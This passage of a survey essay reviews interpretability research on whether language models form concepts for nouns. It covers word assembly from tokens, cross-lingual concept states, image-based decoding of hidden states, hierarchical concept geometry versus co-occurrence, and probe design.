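3. Before a model prints "bat", does it have a state that settles which sense it will use and controls what it prints next? Such a state would do some of the work of an intention, and so put pressure on Hattiangadi and Schoubye and on Baggio and Murphy. Defenders of inherited reference don't need one.
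4. Does training on images or human feedback change a model's states for nouns, or only its answers? This matters to anyone who thinks that text alone is insufficient, and much less to those who think the history of the words is enough.

All sides could accept the same results on other questions, including whether the states for "tiger" and "lion" carry the information that both are animals, whether the model uses that information, and how closely its similarities match people's. They could also agree on whether a model treats "endangered" as a fact about a species and "hungry" as a fact about an animal. Piantadosi and Hill would count such results as evidence about the concept's role, and Bender and Koller as evidence of how much a system can recover about tigers from text.

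## Does a model form a concept apart from the word?

A hidden state for "elephant" could record only that the model has just read those eight letters, and a probe could still recover "animal" from it. If the model also holds a concept apart from the word, some part of the state should also appear for the French "éléphant", for "the biggest land animal", and for "it" in a story about an elephant. Researchers have looked for this part mostly in small open models like Meta's Llama 2 7B (2023), because outsiders can't inspect the hidden states of the leading commercial models.

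### Assembling a word from its pieces

A noun that the tokenizer splits has no input embedding of its own, so the model has to put the word together from its pieces. Researchers call this detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to 2022, when a team found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which their model received as "Libert" and "arian".

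In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the state at a word's last token represents the whole word. They ran Llama 2 7B on ordinary text, took that state, and inserted it into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. It could not recover about 23% of the words from any layer's state. The researchers also made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words. A simple classifier distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy using the last token's state, but only 61% using the previous token's state. The model therefore seems to register that a word is complete, not just that its pieces often occur together.

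Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out where a model assembles a word from its tokens. They artificially split words that have their own token, then compared the assembled state with the state for the intact word. Llama 2 7B assembles "poor" well from "po" and "or", but does badly with "error" from "err" and "or". Both splits end in "or", so any difference at that token must come from the first piece, through attention. When the researchers copied the second-layer attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the result moved towards "poor". Over thousands of such pairs, the swap closed 53% of the gap between a failed and a successful assembly.

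For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", swapping the attention output did almost nothing, while swapping the feed-forward network's output closed 53% of the gap. Attention therefore brings forward information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one. The two had the same roles in all twelve models, though some models needed up to ten layers. When a model fails to combine the pieces, it can miss the word entirely. Given "advance" and "d", Llama 2 7B predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

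When a model successfully combines a word's tokens into a single state, it has a state for the word but not yet a concept. If the model can write out "unhappiness" from that state, this shows only that the state preserves the string. A short noun like "bat" may need no such combining, even though it has two meanings.

### Meaning and spelling in the same state

Attention in each layer consists of several heads, each of which moves different information between tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some heads, called token heads, copy text one token at a time, while others, called concept heads, copy the meaning of a whole word. They disabled each group by replacing its outputs with their average over unrelated text. Without the concept heads, Llama 2 7B got worse at translating words and giving synonyms, but could still copy random tokens.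 Without the token heads, it could still translate but failed to copy random tokens, and it paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy exactly. The researchers compare this to a patient with a brain injury who read the word "canary" as "parrot". The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, one of the four models they tested.

A state for "boat" has to help the model predict rhymes and spellings as well as facts about boats. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the concept heads' weights as a filter to bring out the meaning. A familiar test of word vectors is whether Athens − Greece + China lands nearest to Beijing. Such sums gave the right answer 47% of the time with unfiltered states from Llama 2 7B and 80% of the time with filtered states. A filter built from the token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to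 "coding". With either filter, the sums could turn "cow" into "cows", which makes sense because an English plural changes both meaning and spelling.

These results show that a noun's state holds information beyond the noun's string, and that the model can use that information separately from the string. They don't show that the extra information is about boats or canaries, because it might only record which English words can replace one another.

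### Moving a concept between languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether a model represents "book" the same way in every language. One prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers replaced the model's internal states at the French word with those from the German word. The model then answered with the Chinese word for "book", so the moved states determined the concept and the rest of the prompt determined the language.

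This could still happen if the states stood for a German word and the model had its own way of getting from German to Chinese. The researchers therefore averaged the states for "book" from prompts in several languages. If each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, averaging leaves the concept part intact:

average state for "book" = concept part + average of the language parts

The model translated a state averaged across languages better than a state from a single language, and several other models did too. If concept and language were entangled, the average should have been a muddle that the models translated badly. The models could also write a definition from an averaged state, about as well as when they received the word itself. A state that works for both translating and defining is less likely to be just a step in a translation routine.

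*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to 398 noun concepts and 26 stages in the training of EuroLLM, a small multilingual model. Shared states appeared early in training. However, some apparent gains in translation shouldn't be credited to better French. For example, the French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the model might translate it as "avocado" but switch to "attorney" when the researchers inserted the averaged state. The average came from languages other than French, so it didn't preserve the French ambiguity. This suggests that the average stands for something narrower than the French word.

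When the model was wrong, it more often gave a closely related word, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor", than a completely wrong one. An averaged state therefore seems to pick out an area of meaning, though sometimes not precisely enough to identify one kind.

Körner and colleagues have some evidence that the shared state is not just the English word, even though English dominates the training text of most models. When the output language was Russian or Chinese, states from English prompts worked no better than an average that left English out, and sometimes worse. But EuroLLM's training data also included translated texts, so a shared state could reflect which words translators match with each other rather than information about skirts.

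These swaps work only if they begin early enough. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports this for a model of English and Japanese, and in Llama 2 7B, swaps that begin at about layer 16 or later fail. By then, the model has already copied the relevant information from the noun to the end of the prompt.

### From a description to a concept

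Descriptions separate a concept from its name more clearly than translations do, because no single word in "a small very thin pancake" means "crepe". In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed 15 models example descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right noun, and then a new description followed only by an arrow. They took the model's state at that last arrow as its representation of the concept. A simple classifier sorted these states into categories such as animals and food with about 90% accuracy.

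That state might only be preparing the model to print "crepe". But when the models just had to copy a noun, they were about to print the same word, and the classifier's accuracy fell to between 60% and 85%. So a state formed from a description seems to contain more about what kind of thing is being described than the model needs to print the word. Descriptions often name a category, as "pancake" does, which must make the classifier's task easier. But the classifier also did worse on states from the end of the description, before the arrow, so category words don't explain the whole result.

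In a larger study of Llama 3 70B, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the model named 80% of objects correctly from their descriptions after one example and 89% after 24. To test whether it was just copying answers from the examples, they included the test description among them with a wrong label. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples about other objects, it switched to the right noun.

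The relations among the concepts also became stable as the number of examples grew. The researchers measured the similarity between every pair of concepts for each set of examples, then correlated these similarities between sets. The similarities from 24 examples had a correlation of 0.97 with those from 120. The vector for "moon" could still differ between sets, since rotating all the vectors together wouldn't change the similarities between them.

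The model's states can also be checked against human judgements. SimLex-999 is a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. Similarities between the model's states had a rank correlation of 0.78 with these ratings, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older set of fixed word vectors. In another test, people looked at pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. The model's states predicted their choice 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and because people disagree, even a perfect method could reach only about 68%. The model did worst when people chose by colour or texture.

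Xu and colleagues see these matches as support for conceptual role semantics, the theory that Piantadosi and Hill rely on. The matches suggest that text alone can teach a model much of how people group objects. But the prompt was designed to produce such states, and the researchers caution that models may not use them when writing ordinary text.

### Drawing a hidden state

In *The Elephant in the Question* (November 2026), Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro turned hidden states into pictures, using six models that can both write text and generate images. A model asked which continent the biggest land animal lives on can answer "Africa" without mentioning elephants. The researchers' method, V-LENS, takes the hidden state at "animal", inserts it in place of "thing" in a separate request for "a photo of a thing", and uses the model's own image generator to draw the result.

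States at different layers have different averages and spreads, so the method adjusts each state before inserting it. If h is the state, m is the average state at the layer it comes from, and m′ is the average at the layer where it goes in, then:

x = h − m

inserted state = m′ + s · Dx / ‖Dx‖

D rescales each entry of x to the usual spread at the new layer, ‖Dx‖ is the length of Dx, and s is the typical distance between a state at that layer and the average state there. These quantities all come from unrelated text, so the method involves no training on pictures. The researchers drew each state three times and had three other models judge the pictures. A state counted as a success if at least two of its pictures showed the right object according to at least two judges.

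In the homonym test, 20 words each appeared twice in a sentence, once in each sense. One sentence described a furry bat asleep in an attic and a wooden bat among baseball equipment. Both pictures had to be right. The score is an average over the two possible orders, so it can include halves.

Another test used 30 pairs of descriptions of unnamed objects. For example, one described an elephant and the other a walrus, and both ended in "tusks". The model's state at "tusks" had to yield "elephant" for the first description and "walrus" for the second. The researchers estimated chance scores for both tests by randomly swapping the correct labels.

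The third test used 16 two-step questions, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The researchers counted only the questions that a model answered correctly without naming the animal or object. The table gives the results for states at the last word of the description.

| Model | Homonyms, of 20 (chance) | Description pairs, of 30 (chance) | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
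| BAGEL | 12.5 (6.2) | 2 (1) | 10 of 15 |
| Show-o2 | 15 (7.5) | 8 (4) | 10 of 15 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 15 (7.5) | 4 (2) | 10 of 14 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 15 (7.5) | 6 (3) | 8 of 12 |
| Liquid | 12 (6) | not tested | 11 of 13 |
| Janus-Pro | 11.5 (5.7) | not tested | 4 of 6 |

The homonym result is the strongest. The surrounding words changed the state for "bat" enough for the model to draw two different things. But the models were reading the word, so the result doesn't show that a model chooses a sense before it outputs a word. Evidence of that would be more relevant to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim.

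The results for unnamed objects are much weaker. Only Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0 did clearly better than chance on the description pairs. Scores were better on the two-step questions, but lower on a different set of two-step questions that the researchers wrote to compare versions of the method. On that set, the V-LENS recovered the object in only a third of cases on average across three models, even with several layers to choose from. Drawing the description's last word without its hidden state worked 3% of the time, so context clearly contributed something.

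The object sometimes appears at a word that doesn't suggest it. The researchers told Show-o2 to think about a bicycle while copying an unrelated sentence, and the state at "the" in its copy produced pictures of a bicycle. In two-step questions, the state just before Show-o2's answer produced pictures of the object in 11 of 15 cases at layer 24 and in none at layer 27. The object could still be drawn from its name in a plain sentence at both layers, so the drawing method hadn't simply stopped working.

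The V-LENS's failure to produce a picture of an object is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. On the two-step questions, the researchers also tried to read HunyuanImage-3.0's states as words, using the model's own output vectors. At tokens after the description, this method found the object in 8 of 12 questions, while the V-LENS found it in one. At the last word of the description, reading the states as words found the object in one question, while the V-LENS found it in eight.

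Even if the model draws an elephant, the state at "animal" might contain only "biggest", "land" and "animal", and the model might work out that this means an elephant only when it processes the drawing request. The picture would then show that the model can get from the state to an elephant, but not that it had done so when it answered "Africa". These models also learned from both images and text, so the results don't show what a model can learn about elephants from text alone.

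A model's state may contain a concept that the model doesn't use in its answer. Braun and colleagues come closest to testing this with stories about objects that change, such as bread that goes into a toaster. They trained Show-o2 so that the state at "bread" would produce a picture of brown toast, without training its text answers directly. Its accuracy on the training stories rose from 36% to 50%, but was 35% after training on pictures of the wrong outcome. In HunyuanImage-3.0, wrong pictures helped almost as much as right ones, so the content of the pictures may not explain the gain there.

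On another set of stories, the researchers moved the trained states for the object into the original Show-o2, and its correct answers rose from 41 of 56 to between 47 and 49. This shows that those states affect the answers, but the researchers swapped whole states, which contain much more than the pictures show.

### Testing for one state across words, languages and contexts

A model's vector for a noun changes with the words around it, so it would be too strict to expect the same vector whenever the model processes something about elephants. Goodale and Mascarenhas studied this variation in BERT and similar models in *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings*. They expected the vector for "lawyer" to vary more after "fake" or "future", which change who counts as a lawyer, than after "French" or "bald". The results did not support this, and in one model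 nouns varied most after adjectives like "French". A more reasonable hypothesis is that a model's vectors for elephants have a part in common, and that the model uses this part in the same way each time.

Researchers could test this by identifying the part from some ways of mentioning elephants and then trying it on others. They might average the model's states for the noun "elephant" in several languages and subtract the corresponding average for "walrus". They could then add the difference to the state at the end of a description of a walrus, or at "it" in a story about one, and ask the model what the animal eats, how long its pregnancy lasts and what its name is in Finnish. If all the answers changed to the ones for elephants, the model would be using the same part across words, languages and contexts. If only the name changed, the part would represent just the word.

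The experiment would need a model trained only on text, to rule out help from pictures. It would also need to include similar animals, such as mammoths, since a change from walrus to elephant might only show that the model can tell a sea animal from a land animal. Some questions should be about the species, such as whether it is endangered, rather than about a single animal.

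## Do noun vectors encode "is a" relations or word co-occurrence?

People who have the concept of an elephant can tell elephants from walruses, and they also know that elephants are mammals and that mammals are animals. Researchers have found a geometric pattern in models' noun vectors that seems to match these "is a" relations. But nouns that are close together in a classification also tend to appear close together in text, and that alone might produce the pattern.

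Researchers usually take the classification from WordNet, a database of English that groups words into synsets, sets of synonyms that share one sense. Each noun synset links to a hypernym, a more general noun, so the links lead from "owl" up through "bird" and "animal" to "organism". Some synsets have more than one hypernym, so WordNet isn't a perfect tree. Not all of its categories are natural kinds. Those below "animal" include "mammal" and "reptile", but also "young" and "domestic animal".

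The geometry comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the informal idea that a model encodes a concept as a direction in the space of its vectors. Athens − Greece + China can land near Beijing only if the direction from country to capital is roughly the same for Greece and China. The step from "king" to "queen" gives a direction for male versus female. It is less obvious what the direction for "animal" would be, since "animal" has no natural opposite.

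### Why "animal" should be perpendicular to "bird" minus "animal"

A language model scores a word by taking the product of the model's final state and the word's output vector, so adding a vector to the state changes the score by the product of the added vector and the output vector. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) require that adding the vector for "animal" make animal words more probable without changing their odds relative to each other. If it favoured "dog" over "eagle", it would partly be a vector for "mammal".

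Write **a** for the vector for "animal", **b** for the vector for "bird", and g(y) for the output vector of a word y. The argument then goes like this:

1. Adding **a** must raise the scores of "dog" and "eagle" equally, and the same goes for any two animal words. So **a** · g(y) has a single value for all animal words.
2. By the same reasoning it has a single value for all other words, which we can set to zero by choosing where the space has its origin.
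3. Likewise, **b** · g(y) has one value for bird words and is zero for everything else.
4. It follows that adding **b** − **a** changes the odds between birds and other animals, but not the odds between two birds or between "trout" and "dog".
5. Adding **a** must leave the odds between birds and other animals alone. Park and colleagues measure angles in a way that makes two vectors perpendicular when the concepts they change can vary independently. Therefore **a** · (**b** − **a**) = 0.

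In other words, the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a part perpendicular to it. If vectors had only two numbers, "animal" might be (3, 0), "bird" (3, 2) and "mammal" (3, −2). "Bird" minus "animal" is then (0, 2) and "bird" minus "mammal" is (0, 4), both perpendicular to (3, 0). The vectors for "bird" and "mammal" have a cosine of about 0.38 because they share the animal part. If **a** is the vector for "animal" and **b** is the vector for "bird", the condition is **a** · **b** = **a** · **a**, which means that the projection of **b** onto **a** is **a** itself.

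This result describes ideal vectors, which Park and colleagues don't expect training to produce exactly. They also don't try to explain why a model would have linear representations.

### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the prediction on the output vectors of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, using the 593 noun synsets that had at least 50 words in its vocabulary. They first whitened the vectors by subtracting the average vector and rescaling the results so that the vocabulary was spread equally in every direction. The right angles disappeared when they only subtracted the average.

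Researchers estimated a vector for each synset from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words in the category and 0 for random words, and the average scores were close to both for most synsets. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words scored close to 0.

Next they added the direction from "plant" to "animal". This raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by an average of only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.2, so for many individual pairs the odds rose or fell by a factor of three or more. The model's vectors are therefore close to the ideal on average, but much less so for individual words. These changes also depend only on the output vectors, not on the prompt, so they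 are not evidence of how a model arrives at its final state.

The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was close to zero throughout the noun hierarchy. Results with LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

However, right angles can easily arise by chance. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports much the same pictures for nonsense categories and for random output vectors. One reason is that random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. For vectors with 2,048 entries, as in Gemma, the cosine typically differs from zero by only about 0.02.

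Overlap between categories is a more serious problem. Suppose six words have mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Let the parent category, with vector **a**, contain "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond", and let the child category, with vector **b**, contain the first three. Then **a** · **a** and **a** · **b** are both 1/6, so the condition **a** · **b** = **a** · **a** holds exactly, although neither category makes any sense.

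Park answered an earlier version of the critique with two controls. In the first, the researchers replaced each parent with a random category, and the right angles disappeared. This is expected, since if **a** and **b** are unrelated, **a** · **b** is close to zero and **a** · (**b** − **a**) is close to −**a** · **a**. In the second, they estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The right angles disappeared for shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

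The second control resolves the objection about right angles, but another of the critique's points remains valid. Park and colleagues represent a set of categories such as mammal, bird and fish as a shape with one corner per category, but random categories form such shapes too, since almost any three points make a triangle. Park replies that the words in each category should cluster at the corners, but concedes that in practice they are slightly spread out.

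### Nearby nouns in WordNet are nearby in text

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the geometry is real but offer a simpler explanation for it. They begin with how often two nouns, i and j, occur near each other:

M = (Pij − PiPj) / ½(Pij + PiPj)

Pij is the probability of finding the two nouns close together, and PiPj is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. M is zero when the nouns meet as often as chance predicts, and it can't exceed 2. Using English Wikipedia and a window of 16 words, Nava and Wyart found that the average M falls steeply with d, the number of WordNet links between the nouns. Their fitted curve is:

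f(d) = 1.967 exp(−1.235 d)

For nouns one link apart, like "bird" and "animal", the curve gives 0.57, so they co-occur about 1.8 times as often as expected by chance. Siblings like "flower" and "tree" are two links apart, through "plant", and co-occur about 18% more often than chance. Cousins like "flower" and "bird" are four links apart and co-occur only 1.4% more often than chance. These are averages, and individual pairs can vary widely.

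The next step uses word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. Earlier work showed that one can approximate word2vec's vectors using the eigenvectors of the table of M values. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that only changes in scale when we multiply it by the table, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it scales. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the word vectors, and those with the largest eigenvalues account for the most variation.

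Four nouns are enough to show what happens. The fitted curve gives these values:

| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| tree | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| bird | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |
| fish | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.166 | 1.967 |

Take the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which is positive for the plants and negative for the animals. Multiplying it by the first row gives 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014, or about 2.11. The second row gives the same number, and the last two give −2.11, so the pattern comes back 2.11 times as large. The table has four such patterns:

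| Pattern (flower, tree, bird, fish) | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | nothing; all four share it | 2.16 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | plants from animals | 2.11 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | flower from tree | 1.80 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | bird from fish | 1.80 |

The second pattern divides the nouns into plants and animals, even though the words "plant" and "animal" aren't in the table. If we kept only the first two patterns, "flower" and "tree" would have identical vectors, and so would "bird" and "fish". Distinguishing them takes further coordinates. The broad split comes before the finer ones because its eigenvalue is larger than theirs by 2 × (0.166 − 0.014). This difference is positive whenever nouns from the same group co-occur more often than nouns from different groups.

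Nava and Wyart prove that the same order holds in symmetric trees with any number of levels if M is positive and decreases with distance. When the general nouns are included, the first pattern varies only with a noun's level in the tree.

The theory also predicts approximate right angles. In a symmetric tree, bird words are about as similar to animal words in general as animal words are to one another, so **a** · **b** = **a** · **a** roughly holds. To check this, Nava and Wyart built vectors from the fitted curve and ran Park and colleagues' test on them, including the separate 70% samples. The cosines were close to zero for true parents and clearly different for random ones.

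However, Nava and Wyart calculated those vectors from WordNet distances, not directly from text, so the tree was there from the start. Their result shows that a smooth decline in co-occurrence is enough to produce the right angles, but not that real word counts, with all their irregularities, are enough. Testing that would require running the same test on vectors calculated from the Wikipedia counts.

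### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

Nava and Wyart tested the order of the splits on real vectors. They sampled small trees from WordNet, each with 15 nouns on four levels and two nouns directly below every noun above the bottom level. For each tree, they scored the overlap between the leading eigenvectors that the theory predicts and those of the real vectors, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same set of directions). Both the word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's output vectors matched the theory much better than shuffled vectors did. They also matched it better than vectors shuffled only within each tree, a stricter control.

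The word2vec result is less surprising, because the researchers computed these vectors directly from the table of M values instead of training a network. Gemma learned by predicting the next token, so its agreement with the theory is more informative.

Nava and Wyart tested only a tidy part of the vocabulary. They kept the 11,735 nouns that were single tokens and had a clear main sense. They gave each synset a single parent and skipped over synsets with no suitable noun. Only 21 nouns could top a 15-noun tree, while 144 could top a seven-noun tree. Real taxonomies are much less regular than these trees, and the proofs don't strictly apply to them.

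The main results also concern output vectors. The researchers tested hidden states by giving Gemma and a small Llama model single nouns and taking the states from the middle layer. The match was still better than for shuffled vectors, but they describe it as much weaker than for output vectors. That could mean that hidden states depend less on co-occurrence, or just that the middle-layer state for a noun on its own is a poor way to measure that dependence.

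In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) help explain why a language model should resemble word2vec. They argue that next-token training pushes a model's vectors towards the main patterns in a table of which words can follow which contexts. In a small artificial dataset of sentences like "The organism that grows roots is…", the first pattern separated plants from animals and the second separated mammals from other animals. They also predict that a model learns the stronger patterns earlier in training. But their theory treats each context's vector as freely adjustable, so it leaves out the layers that compute those vectors in a real transformer.

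### "Is a" relations in hidden states

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could identify a concept's parent in a hierarchy from the hidden states of four models. They learned a linear map from the state for a child, such as "Tokyo", to a later state for its parent, "Japan", and tested it on branches of the hierarchy left out of training. For organisms, the method picked the right parent 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. When they shuffled the parent labels among items in the same domain and at the same level of the hierarchy as a control, overall accuracy fell below 2%.

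The researchers also tried to change the model's answer by adding the direction for a different parent. For organisms, this worked 65% of the time in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, but only 12% of the time in Qwen3 14B, even though the right parent was easy to recover from both models' hidden states. So hidden states carry information about "is a" relations, but a model's answers don't necessarily depend on the directions that researchers find.

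An "is a" relation also has a direction, since birds are animals but not all animals are birds. Co-occurrence as Nava and Wyart measure it has no direction, because "bird" is near "animal" exactly as often as "animal" is near "bird". *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tested whether probes detect direction by reversing the order of the words in each pair. Accuracy for hypernyms dropped by only 0.07 to 0.09, so the probes detected more than the fact that two words were related. Co-occurrence could still be the source, because "animal" appears near "bird", "fish" and many other nouns, and a probe could learn to recognize general nouns from that.

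The evidence that noun vectors encode the logic of "is a" relations is mixed. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, tested whether probes' predictions were asymmetric and transitive (if owls are birds and birds are animals, then owls are animals). They trained the probes only on direct links, so that the probes couldn't learn transitivity from examples, and found that the models' vectors encoded these properties only moderately well. They also cite a 2020 study by Ravichander and colleagues, in which a probe for hypernyms scored over 90% when one word of each pair had appeared in its training data, but below 60%, not far above chance, when both words were new, suggesting that a probe can do well by memorizing words.

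Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied 23 models and found that they arrange concepts in similar ways and that changes of context move those concepts similarly. For example, asking a model to think about a noun's category shifts its state differently from asking about its sensory properties, and the shifts in one model help to predict those in another. They report that co-occurrence statistics can't fully account for the similarity between models. A co-occurrence table with one row per noun can't explain how context moves a noun, and Nava and Wyart leave that question open. But the models learned from much the same kinds of text, so their agreement doesn't show whether they share a grasp of kinds or richer statistics.

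A tree doesn't capture everything in the geometry either. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) found that models arrange concepts about arguments much as they arrange concepts about warfare, and concepts about ideas much as they arrange concepts about food. WordNet puts the two domains in each pair far apart. But people write about attacking an argument or digesting an idea, so the similarity could well come from text here too.

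### Does a statistical origin count against kinds?

Even if Nava and Wyart are right that the geometry comes from word co-occurrence, the model has still learned something about animals. People write about birds and fish in the same passages partly because birds and fish have a lot in common as animals. Co-occurrence therefore carries information about the classification, and a model that learns which words occur together also learns some of the classification. A child may also learn what birds are partly by noticing that wings and feathers go together, and nobody concludes from this that the child has no concept of birds.

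"Co-occurrence" also covers very different relations between words. "Dog" occurs near "leash", but we learn little from that about what kind of thing a dog is. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's artificial sentences, "dog" and "cat" never appear together, but they get similar vectors because both can complete "The organism that stays warm-blooded is…". This similarity still comes from word statistics, but those statistics reflect which properties things have, and much of what we know about a kind consists of such properties.

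The statistical explanation does weaken one argument for representation. Park and colleagues' derivation suggests that a model has this geometry because it must be able to change one concept without disturbing others. If the same geometry follows from word counts, finding it in a model isn't evidence of that requirement. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organization may be useful to a model but doesn't arise because it is useful.

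On theories like Coelho Mollo and Millière's, a state represents something only if selection gave it the function of carrying that information. The sound of a heartbeat carries information about the heart, but hearts weren't selected for making that sound. The tree-like geometry could likewise be a by-product. It could also have since acquired a function, if later layers came to rely on it and training preserved it because it improved the model's predictions. Researchers can't tell which is true from the geometry's origin alone, so they would have to find out what the model does with it.

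Whether noun vectors encode "is a" relations or word co-occurrence matters little to defenders of inherited reference, such as Mandelkern and Linzen, because the word "bird" has the same history either way. It matters more to Piantadosi and Hill, because on their view the geometry of the vectors helps give "bird" its meaning only if it supports the right inferences, such as from being a bird to being an animal but not the reverse.

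### Nouns that keep the wrong company

The two readings predict different results for nouns that often appear with words from another category. Dolphins, for example, are mammals, but people often write about them alongside fish. Sakata and colleagues report a result for dolphins that fits the co-occurrence reading. From Llama 3.1 8B's states, their method correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans, the group that includes whales, but at the next level up it chose "fish" over "mammal". The researchers had kept only relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice test, so the model could probably classify dolphins correctly in some other way. This is a single example, but researchers could collect hundreds like it.

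A fuller test would compare two sets of noun pairs, one where the pairs co-occur equally often but differ in how closely WordNet relates them, and one where they are equally close in WordNet but differ in how often they co-occur. If the similarity of a model's hidden states varied with co-occurrence in the second set but not with WordNet closeness in the first, there would be no reason to think the hidden states encode more than co-occurrence. If similarity did vary with WordNet closeness in the first set, co-occurrence counts alone could not explain it. The test would also need to control for shared contexts, since two nouns can have similar neighbours without ever appearing together.

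Researchers could then shift the state for "dolphin" from "fish" towards "mammal" and ask the model whether dolphins breathe air, produce milk and have gills. If all the answers changed together, that would suggest the direction partly encodes an "is a" relation. If the shift mainly made words like "net" and "reef" less likely, the direction would seem to encode mostly word co-occurrence.

Invented nouns would give the cleanest comparison, because researchers could control all the training text that mentions them. They could train a model on text that states once or twice that a "wug" is a bird but otherwise mentions wugs only in passages about fish. If the model's state for "wug" moved towards its states for bird nouns, and the model inferred that wugs have feathers, the stated classification would have outweighed the word's co-occurrence with fish.

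## Does a model use the category information that probes find?

A probe that sorts hidden states into "living" and "not living" with 97% accuracy may show very little about the model. The probe might have memorized the nouns. Even if it hasn't, the model may never use the information the probe found. For instance, if the tree-like geometry of noun vectors came from word co-occurrence, it could be a by-product with no effect on the model's output.

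### A probe for "living thing"

A researcher building such a probe needs labelled nouns, which WordNet can supply. *Living Machines* (2020), a study of unusual cases of animacy, counts a sense of a noun as living if it falls under WordNet's entry for living things, which covers people, animals, plants and microorganisms. Many researchers instead study animacy, which also involves being sentient or able to act on purpose. An oak is alive but does nothing on purpose. If all the living nouns were animals and all the others were furniture, a probe for "moves by itself" would do as well as a probe for "living". The list should therefore also include living things that aren't animals, such as oaks and yeast, and nonliving things that move, such as rivers and robots.

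Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, built a probe for animacy using five-word sentences like "The lawyer questioned the judge", with 100 target nouns, 4,000 sentences for training and 1,000 for testing. To keep the rest of the sentence from revealing the noun's animacy, they had to allow odd sentences like "The car betrayed the judge". As a check, they ran the same test on GloVe, a set of static word vectors like word2vec's. GloVe's vector for the noun predicted its animacy well, but its vectors for the other words did no better than chance.

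The researcher also has to choose which token to probe, and the noun itself isn't always the best choice. Klafka and Ettinger found that in the original GPT, from 2018, the subject's animacy was easier to recover at the verb and the object than at the subject. Context can also change the correct label. In *When Language Models Fall in Love* (2023), a single verb that implied animacy clearly shifted LLaMA-7B's predictions after an inanimate noun towards those for an animate one. If a researcher labels every "stone" as inanimate, a model that represents a stone as animate in a fairy tale where it gets married would be marked wrong.

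Choosing a layer is easier, because the researcher can try them all. But the best of 30 layers will score well partly by luck, so the researcher should choose the layer using one set of nouns and report its score on another.

The last two choices are the classifier and the test split. A linear probe can only draw a flat boundary between the two groups of states, while a small neural network can draw a complicated one, and so can more easily learn each noun's category separately. Whether this matters depends on the split, because if "tiger" appears in different sentences in the training and test sets, a probe can classify the test sentence correctly just by recognizing "tiger".

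### Random labels and memorized nouns

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. They give each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the labels follow no pattern, the probe can only learn them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is then:

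selectivity = accuracy on true labels − accuracy on random labels

Hewitt and Liang tried this on parts of speech, with 45 possible labels and hidden states from ELMo, a language model from before transformers took over. Three probes had almost the same accuracy but very different selectivity:

| Probe | True labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
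| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

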